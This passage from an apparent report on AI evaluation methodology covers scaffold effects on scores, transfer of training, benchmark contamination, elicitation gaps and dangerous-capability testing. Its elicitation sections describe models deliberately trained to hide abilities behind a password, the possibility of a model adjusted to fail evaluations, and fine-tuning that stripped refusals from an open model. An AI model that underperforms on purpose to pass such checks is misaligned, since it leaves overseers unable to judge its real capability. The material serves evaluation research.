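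The scaffold behind the large drop splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their replies. It usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question. In a related experiment, Gringras found that safety scores on most benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on whether the same questions were multiple-choice or open-ended. Part of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from the change in question format rather than a change in how the model would treat a user.

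This scaffold also affected models in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of acceptable answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two gives a gain of one point, which hides both changes. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the testing software, so an independent replication would be useful, though that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

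Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score combining all four benchmarks at 0.251, but the data were consistent with anything from 0 to 0.879. A score whose reliability is so uncertain is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. The practical alternative is to test each model in the scaffold its users will have.

### A crossed test that evaluators could copy

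Evaluators who want to compare models, and not just finished products, need a crossed test, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives two models in two scaffolds as the minimum. That can show whether one model gains more than the other from a change of scaffold, but it says little about how either would do in a third. The studies above suggest something larger:

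| Part of the test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three close rivals, one clearly weaker model and one clearly stronger | The rivals test the ranking that buyers care about, and the other two show whether scaffold gains change with ability |
| Scaffolds | One minimal, one general-purpose and two that model makers built for their own models | Very similar scaffolds would make the scaffold look unimportant |
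| Tasks | 100, from several benchmarks | A scaffold that helps with one kind of work may hinder another |
| Repeats | Three attempts at each task by every model in every scaffold | Repeats separate luck from real interactions |

This comes to 5 × 4 × 100 × 3, or 6,000 attempts, which is fewer than Wang and colleagues made. Scaffolds should usually take priority over extra tasks or repeats. Take the earlier example, with σ²_M = 1 and σ²_MA = 0.5, and suppose that σ²_IM is 1 and σ²_e is 3.3 and consists entirely of luck. An evaluator who can afford 1,200 attempts per model could spend them in several ways:

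| Scaffolds | Tasks | Repeats | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 300 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 100 | 1 | 0.95 |

Twelve scaffolds give the best ranking, but the table doesn't include the work of setting each one up. Three repeats improve the ranking no more than extra tasks would, but they let the evaluator see how much of an apparent interaction is due to chance.

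Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks also saves money if the aim is a general ranking. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for the same number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks from each would cost around $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

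Evaluators should run each company's scaffold with other companies' models. If Claude models run only in Claude Code and GPT models only in Codex, evaluators can't tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in both products, so this is often possible. Where a company blocks it, evaluators can compare models in the neutral scaffolds and separately report how each company's model performs in its own scaffold, as a result for the complete system.

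The tasks, model settings, time limits and computing environment should stay the same throughout the test. Each scaffold should keep its own prompts, retry rules and method of shortening the record, because these are what the test compares. The evaluator should publish the average score for each combination of model and scaffold, the share of variance due to each source, and the number of times two models swap ranks between scaffolds. Recalculating the results many times with random selections of the tasks shows which swaps are more than chance. The reliability figure should be calculated for the three close rivals alone, because including models with a wider range of ability would inflate it.

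The evaluator should also record how many attempts ended without an answer. If a model scores badly in one scaffold mainly because it ran out of time or produced replies the scaffold couldn't parse, fixing that fault and rerunning those attempts will show more about the model than another hundred tasks would.

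## How can a general gain be told from a narrow one?

A higher score on a single benchmark can come from memorised answers, a narrow skill or a broad improvement. To tell a general gain from a narrow one, evaluators have to test a model on tasks less and less like those it trained on and see where the improvement stops. When psychologists run such tests on people, the improvement usually stops close to the trained task. There is much less direct evidence for AI models. Models that score higher on one benchmark do tend to score higher on others, but that could be because some models had far more training.

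### Practice gains on intelligence tests

People usually score higher when they take an intelligence test a second time. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite a meta-analysis of 75 samples in which the average gain was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 3.6 IQ points. The gain was larger when people were coached before the second test or given the same questions again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 for an alternative version. The gain is often almost as large for new questions that differ only on the surface as for identical ones, so people seem to learn how to solve a type of question as well as remember particular answers.

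*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three common explanations for score gains on a retest. People may improve in the ability itself, pick up strategies and answers that help only on the test, or become familiar with the materials. Only the first should help much with other kinds of work.

Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, looked for such an improvement by comparing different tests. Some tests reflect the general factor more than others, and a test's g loading is its correlation with that factor. If practice raised general ability, gains should be largest on the tests with the highest loadings. They tended to be smallest there. An invented set of tests shows the calculation:

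| Test | g loading | Gain on retest (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern reasoning | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeating digits | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Copying symbols quickly | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two columns correlate at −0.95, but a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the gains. If every gain in the table were half a standard deviation higher, the correlation would be the same, even though pattern reasoning would have improved a good deal. A negative correlation therefore doesn't rule out a modest general gain alongside larger narrow ones.

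This technique, which psychologists call the method of correlated vectors, has other problems. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) reviews research on its use in comparing groups of people. The method can attribute a difference to the general factor when most of it has other causes, and it can miss a difference that the general factor did cause. Wicherts also applied the method to a 60-question reasoning test after replacing one group's questions with ones about anger and anxiety, or about personality. The results still indicated that the groups differed in general ability. This demonstration analyzed individual questions, so it is weaker evidence against comparisons of whole tests.

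A stricter approach asks whether a test works the same way for everyone at the same level of ability:

P(X | θ, v) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the result on a question, θ is the underlying ability and v is the group a person belongs to. Wicherts uses the formula to compare groups, but v could also record whether someone has practised. Suppose people of equal ability solve 50% of the questions without practice and 70% with it. The formula then fails, and the extra 20 points reflect something other than ability. To use this check, researchers need to estimate θ from tests that practice did not affect.

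### How far training transfers in people

Courses designed to improve thinking in general have mostly improved performance only on similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the training. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses with 21,968 participants in all. Some participants had trained their working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. Others had played video games or taken lessons in music or chess. The table gives the average gains over control groups, in standard deviations:

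| Studies and corrections | Working-memory training, effect on other memory tasks | All programmes, effect on dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Far transfer almost disappears when the trained group is compared with an active control group, which spends the same period on another demanding activity and so also expects to improve. It also almost disappears after correction for publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. About two thirds of the near transfer remains after both adjustments. Sala and Gobet found in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that near transfer was proportional to the similarity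 between the training and the test.

The figure of exactly zero deserves some caution. When the statistical test found no clear sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But the uncorrected comparison with active controls gives only 0.04, so this choice can't have hidden much of an effect. The studies were also small, typically with about 20 people per group, and the analysis covered only tests taken immediately after training. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, reached the same conclusion and found little or no real difference between types of programme.

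Years of schooling have a larger effect on IQ. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites estimates that children gain 5.23 IQ points from starting school a year earlier and 2.06 from an extra year of basic education. It describes the estimate of 1.20 points for a year of higher education as doubtful because the research behind it had a weaker design.

Even these gains may consist of many specific skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten cognitive tests at age 70. More education was associated with higher scores at 70, but through particular skills rather than the general factor. Broad training can therefore raise scores on many tests without improving any single general ability. AI developers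 would often be satisfied with such gains.

### The same test for models

With models, the experiment can start from copies of one checkpoint. Testers train some copies on a single task, such as repairing Python programs, and give the control copies the same amount of training on something unrelated. These copies serve as an active control group, which is needed because almost any extra training can change how a model formats or ends its answers. All the copies then attempt new Python repairs (near), repairs in another programming language (middle) and medical diagnosis (far). The testers should decide how far each task is from the training before they see the results. They should also choose tasks on which the controls score around 50%, to leave room for improvement.

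The pattern of gains can distinguish three explanations. In this invented example, three models have improved equally on a published benchmark, and the table gives their lead over control copies in percentage points:

| Test | Memorised answers | Narrow skill | Broader gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same questions, reworded | 20 | 29 | 30 |
| New questions of the same type | 2 | 27 | 29 |
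| Related task | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unrelated task | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Rewording a test's questions does little to distinguish a narrow skill from a general gain. Research on retesting suggests the same, since people often keep almost all of their practice gains when only the surface details of a question change. Evaluators need new questions to rule out memorised answers, and different tasks to rule out a narrow skill.

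Existing studies contain parts of this experiment. Composition-RL showed near transfer, from pairs of linked maths problems to chains of three. The K2 Team saw farther transfer when reinforcement learning on other work improved their model's results on command-line tasks, but without a control copy, it is unclear how much of that gain any reinforcement learning would have produced. The experiments with artificial arithmetic showed that how far a gain spreads also depends on the base model.

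Changing a benchmark's format can also expose a narrow gain, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. The new wording may be harder, or the model may be sensitive to phrasing in general, so a drop after rewording doesn't prove memorisation. If the score of a control copy that was never trained on the questions drops just as far, memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

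### What contamination does to a score

Researchers can also measure memorisation by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* mixed different numbers of copies of the MATH benchmark into the web text used to train models of several sizes. Scores rose with both the number of copies and the size of the model.

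Even one copy had a striking effect on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers often describe the way loss falls with training compute C by a formula like this:

L = E + A / C^α

A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from results. As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves E, the error that no amount of training on the same kind of data would remove. Models trained with a single copy of the test in their data reached a loss below the value of E for clean data. According to the formula, they therefore predicted the test text better than a model of any size trained on clean data would. Loss doesn't measure the share of problems solved, so a loss below E doesn't mean that the models could solve every maths problem.

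Written solutions are harder to memorise than multiple-choice answers, and the difficulty grows exponentially with length. A model with a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly would recite a 10-token answer without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 500-token solution less than 1% of the time. Memorisation also mattered less when models picked their tokens more randomly, probably because one unusual choice can interrupt a recited solution. Long solutions therefore give some protection against contamination, but none against narrow skill, since a model can learn a method for one type of problem and apply it to new examples of that type.

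More training on fresh data also weakened the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's separate training questions raised or lowered the test score, depending on how much contamination there had been in pretraining. This complicates train-before-test, because the same fine-tuning could help a clean model and hurt a contaminated one. Testing on new questions is a more reliable safeguard.

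### One factor behind many benchmarks

Another way to look for general ability is to compare many models' scores on many benchmarks. Researchers put the scores in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The first component is the weighted total of the columns that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance of that total is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, λ₁, and with K benchmarks the component's share of all the variance is λ₁ / K. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the share is

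(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.9 give (1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4, or 92.5%.

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and programming. In tests of people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six areas of creativity, and it was stable in random groups of 60 models. Zhang and colleagues found that giving models equal task training beforehand strengthens the pattern.

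The number of factors depends partly on the tasks and the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) studied 60 models on a more varied set of 44 tasks and found several distinct skills, such as understanding long documents. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but two benchmarks that rely heavily on knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, had something in common beyond that factor. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some studies divide up all the variance and others only the variance that the tests share.

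### Why a common factor need not be one ability

Differences in training compute could produce a large first component even if each benchmark tested a separate ability. Suppose a model's score on each of four benchmarks is the sum of an effect of compute, which is the same on all four, and a strength specific to that benchmark, with the four strengths unrelated to each other. If the effect of compute has a standard deviation of 3 and each strength has a standard deviation of 1, any two benchmarks correlate at 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92.5% of the variance. Among models with the same compute, the correlation would be zero.

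Such a component would also shrink if developers used more similar amounts of compute. With a standard deviation of 1 for compute's effect, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the component's share to 62.5%. Krakauer observed a very similar fall on four benchmarks, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models had begun to specialise, particularly in reasoning. This may explain the fall, but so could a narrower range of models. The later group also contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

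Some of the correlation between benchmarks is associated with model size. Kearns analysed 19 varied reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The number of parameters accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining 0.48 is not a clean measure of shared ability, because models of equal size can still differ in compute if they train on different amounts of text. The adjustment may also remove some real ability, since larger models may score better because they are more capable.

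Krakauer points out that models' scores can also rise together because their training texts overlap, each release aims to improve on the last, and developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. Psychologists have had a related argument about people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson proposed that a general factor appears because tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. If four tests each used a random 50 of 100 unrelated skills, any two would share 25 skills on average and correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component would then explain about 63% of the variance, even with no general ability.

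A model's score on the first component can also rise through narrow tuning. With four equally weighted benchmarks, each weight is 0.5, so improving by one standard deviation on a single benchmark raises the component score by 0.5, the same as improving by a quarter of a standard deviation on all four. Evaluators therefore have to look at the separate scores as well. If a tuned model does much better on one benchmark than its other results would predict, the gain is probably narrow.

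### Rating what each question demands

A newer approach rates the questions themselves, so its results depend less on which models are in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rating guides. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

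The two extra scales matter because a question can be hard or easy for reasons unrelated to ability. A familiar question may be easy because the model has memorised it. Getting ten simple additions all correct is harder than getting one correct, even though each requires the same arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how hard each answer was to guess, since multiple-choice options can make a demanding question easier.

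Zhou and colleagues profile a model by measuring how its success changes as each demand increases, which gives it an ability level on each scale. In their example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. An average score doesn't allow this kind of prediction. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, but a reader can't tell from that score which problems it is likely to get wrong.

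Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a separate program, trained on the ratings and a model's past results to estimate the model's chance of success on each new question. The program predicted better than alternatives that worked directly from the question's text, including fine-tuned language models. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. Evaluators need such predictions to tell how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

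The profiles of 15 models also suggest that different kinds of training improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, were better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people. The models came from only three families and differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than training copies of one model in different ways would provide.

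Demand profiles could also help to detect narrow tuning. Suppose a model's results on other tasks predict a score of 55% on a programming benchmark, but it scores 80%. The extra 25 points may come from memorised questions, familiarity with the format or a skill that the ratings don't cover, and testing the model on new questions would help to show which. Evaluators should leave the suspect benchmark out when they build the profile, because tuning for it would otherwise raise the model's estimated abilities and hide part of the gap.

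## How far can later tuning and scaffolding raise a measured capability?

Later tuning and scaffolding have raised measured scores by between zero and several tens of percentage points. The largest gains came when a model had received little post-training or was running in a poor scaffold. Gains were usually much smaller when the developer had already trained the model thoroughly for similar work. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2023 to 2025, so the exact gains may not hold for current models.

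Narrow tuning can make a model look more capable than it is, but in a safety evaluation, underestimating a model is the greater risk. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score that better elicitation would obtain. Nobody knows the best score a model could reach, so an experiment can only show how much a particular elicitation effort raises the score.

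### Why a failed test proves little on its own

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. People who download or steal a model's weights can fine-tune it, and people who can only send it messages may still find better prompts and tools than the evaluator did. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to conceal if evaluators try to improve the model's performance.

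If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail every attempt about one time in 20. A thousand straight failures would lower that limit to about 0.3%, but only for the same weights, prompt and scaffold. The model might still succeed often with a web browser or after a week of fine-tuning. A failed test is therefore informative only if the testers state what they tried and how much time, money and computing power they spent.

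The right amount of elicitation effort depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The same test score could therefore be close to the most a lone amateur could get from a model but far below what a well-funded team could get.

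To keep the work manageable, METR sorts failures by how easy they would be to fix. A spurious failure, such as a badly formatted reply or a bug that cuts off the instructions, would disappear after a little training or a repair to the scaffold. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A third category, trade-offs, covers failures where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. A model that checks every step, for example, may run out of time on long tasks. Evaluators improve the model and scaffold on practice tasks, then test on separate ones. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, they repair it and rerun the task, or count the task as a success.

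How evaluators treat spurious failures can change a score considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts with 40 successes, 25 spurious failures and 35 real ones, the plain score is 40%, and counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 65%. If the evaluators instead repaired the spurious failures and the model then succeeded as often as in the other 75 attempts, the score would be about 53%. Counting all the spurious failures as successes takes little work and errs on the side of caution. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and hasn't confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. It also warns that evaluators who misclassify failures could overestimate or underestimate a model's capability.

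### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether 10 extra points on a maths test are worth more than 10 on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model. C′ is the computing power a similar model would have needed to reach the improved score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have, and a gain of 1 means it didn't help.

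In one example, a verifier model rates many candidate solutions to a maths problem, and the highest-rated one is selected. Training the verifier on feedback about every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points, from 52%. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72% with the verifier trained only on final answers, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to using about 8 times as much pretraining compute (200^(8/20)).

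The result depends heavily on how much extra compute raises the benchmark score. If 200 times the compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. Davidson and colleagues' straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, and they describe some of these estimates as implausibly high. Many of their other figures are lower limits, which they obtained by finding a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it.

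| Enhancement (2023 estimates) | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | From 1 on translation to over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
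| An agent scaffold for programming | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Someone who can't afford to pretrain a frontier model might therefore still improve one considerably. But the figures come mainly from the papers that introduced each technique, and those papers may have used benchmarks that suited it. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step prompting on more recent models, they found smaller gains.

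These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because many current models can already reason step by step and use tools when they are released. AISI's protocol says that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty, but it attributes this to existing research and the range matches the 2023 survey's, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. Newer results are usually given in percentage points, such as the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained on ARC-AGI-3 from two settings changes. Converting that into a compute-equivalent gain would require scores from similar models with different amounts of pretraining, which OpenAI has not published.

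### How much did agents gain?

METR (2024) measured how post-training and scaffolding affected GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as fixing a server or answering questions with web research. The base version completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in a similar scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%.

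The last gain, from METR's work, was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so if those errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service, and says it left many obvious techniques untried. The 25-point gain from post-training may be too large, because METR had spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model.

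METR likens the effect of post-training to that of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10 on these tasks. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and the two models may differ in other ways.

Scaffolds built by outsiders have sometimes added more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest complete agent on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase" in the average success rate. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A starting score of 40% would rise to nearly 80% in the first case and nearly 56% in the second.

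In AISI's latest results, the two lines had begun to converge. This may mean that scaffolds matter less for newer models, but AISI also suggests that the benchmark may have become too easy or that scaffold builders had not yet caught up. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what models can easily do, but thinks the gap may remain large for messy work that is hard to check. The GPT-5.6 Sol result suggests that even heavily trained models can still show large gaps on unfamiliar tasks.

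AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do. It often lacks access to fine-tuning, does not use as much computing power per task as it could, and does not always build a scaffold for the task. Its scores are better read as levels that models have reached than as limits on what attackers could achieve.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI had full access to the weights when it tested how dangerous others could make gpt-oss-120b, a model it planned to release for anyone to download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

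In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts' 54%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a web browser, which means much less of it came from greater knowledge or skill in the model.

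In cybersecurity, the gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Other methods, including training on successful examples from another model, added no more than 4 points. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which its earlier training was meant to correct.

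The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every internal test. On external biology tests, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek's model or the other open models, so those could have scored higher too. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either area.

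"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI's team achieved. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. They also note that further pretraining might add knowledge that their reinforcement learning could not. Their study is still much stronger evidence than a test of the released model, which would have missed most of the measured change in biology.

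### Recovering a hidden ability

Evaluators can't normally check how much of an ability their methods have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The tasks were harmless, such as programming and maths.

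The score with the password shows how much there is to recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 42% after fine-tuning, the evaluators have recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

Fine-tuning worked well when the examples were good. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because each answer carries less information. Training on examples from one subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked the subjects with different passwords.

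Poor examples were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models usually did better than that weaker model but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many examples they received. This matters for evaluations that fine-tune a newer model on an older model's answers, as Anthropic did when testing Claude 3 for dangerous abilities. It also matters for abilities beyond those of any available human expert, because nobody can write good enough examples.

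Reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did worse in maths when the locked model imitated a model that rarely solved the problems, because there were too few correct answers to reinforce.

The study provides less evidence about prompting. An ordinary prompt drew out only the weak performance, as the researchers intended, and fine-tuning revealed the models' remaining ability. The researchers made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts, and they consider these models a poor test of prompting methods. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can find abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but not how much a skilled prompter would have found.

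Abilities hidden by accident may also be harder to recover. In a small experiment with artificial functions, models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. METR suggests that evaluators try their whole procedure on a password-locked model. If they fail to recover an ability they know is there, they shouldn't trust the same procedure to show that another model lacks one.

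### What published tests leave out

Readers of academic papers often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get the best performance from a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among the papers on reasoning models with analysable full text, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on, though that setting made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

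Several small losses can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, preserved 90% of the achievable performance, only 39% would remain. The calculation assumes that the losses multiply independently, but in practice a good choice in one area can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

The audit also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The larger figure relies on estimated dates for most papers, but the smaller one may be too low for papers in general if researchers who report dates are also more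 likely to use recent models. The audit measures poor reporting rather than the elicitation gap itself, because a paper that omits its settings may still have used good ones.

### Learning curves in place of single scores

A learning curve shows how a score changes as evaluators spend more on training, like the lines that *No Second Run* fitted to scores after different amounts of fine-tuning. These two invented models look identical as released:

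| Spent on fine-tuning | Cedar's score | Elm's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 27 | 28 |
| $10,000 | 29 | 36 |
| $100,000 | 30 | 44 |

Cedar has nearly levelled off, while Elm gains 8 points with every tenfold increase in spending. If a score of 50 would be dangerous and Elm's trend continued, reaching it would cost

$1,000 × 10^((50 − 28) / 8) ≈ $560,000

The evaluator can compare that cost with the resources of a likely attacker. The curve also shows that if fine-tuning became ten times cheaper, an attacker with $10,000 could bring Elm to 44 instead of 36. However, the $560,000 figure depends on extending the line well beyond the last test, and a dangerous ability may improve suddenly or stop improving before that point.

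Existing studies contain curves of this kind. METR recalculated its agents' scores for smaller token budgets and found that the scores levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Wallace and colleagues plotted biology scores over the course of training. They also fitted a curve to repeated attempts at professional cybersecurity exercises and estimated that a 75% success rate would take 367 attempts per exercise. A fuller evaluation would draw separate curves for fine-tuning, computing power per task and work on the scaffold, because a model may have reached its limit on one but not the others.

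A model whose score stops rising with further tuning may not have reached its limit. Greenblatt and colleagues tested models that showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. When these models were tuned on poor examples, their scores without the password levelled off well below that ability. An evaluator who didn't have the password could easily have mistaken that plateau for the models' limit.

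A curve of a model's scores can't show the effect of a method that nobody has invented yet. An evaluator testing GPT-3 in 2020 could have plotted its scores against the number of examples in the prompt, but that curve would not have shown the gains from methods applied the next year. In 2021, researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to use a web browser and to choose the best of several answers. On a test of truthfulness, this improved a small version more than increasing its training compute 220-fold would have.

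Evaluators can check how far off their earlier estimates were. METR recommends asking another team to try to beat a published result, and comparing projected performance with what agents later achieve. If developers kept old models available, evaluators could also retest the same weights each year with the latest methods. The differences in scores would show how much earlier tests had underestimated the models and help evaluators choose a safety margin, although the next method could still produce a larger gain than any before it.

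## How does the distinction change dangerous-capability thresholds?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The threshold should not depend on the source of the ability, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it learned how in fine-tuning as in pretraining. But the source does affect which score to compare with the threshold. A cheap training run may greatly raise the score of a model that has had little tuning, while a heavily tuned model may be close to its limit. The source also affects how easily other people can reproduce the ability, whether the developer can remove it, and how soon to test again.

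### What the main frameworks measure

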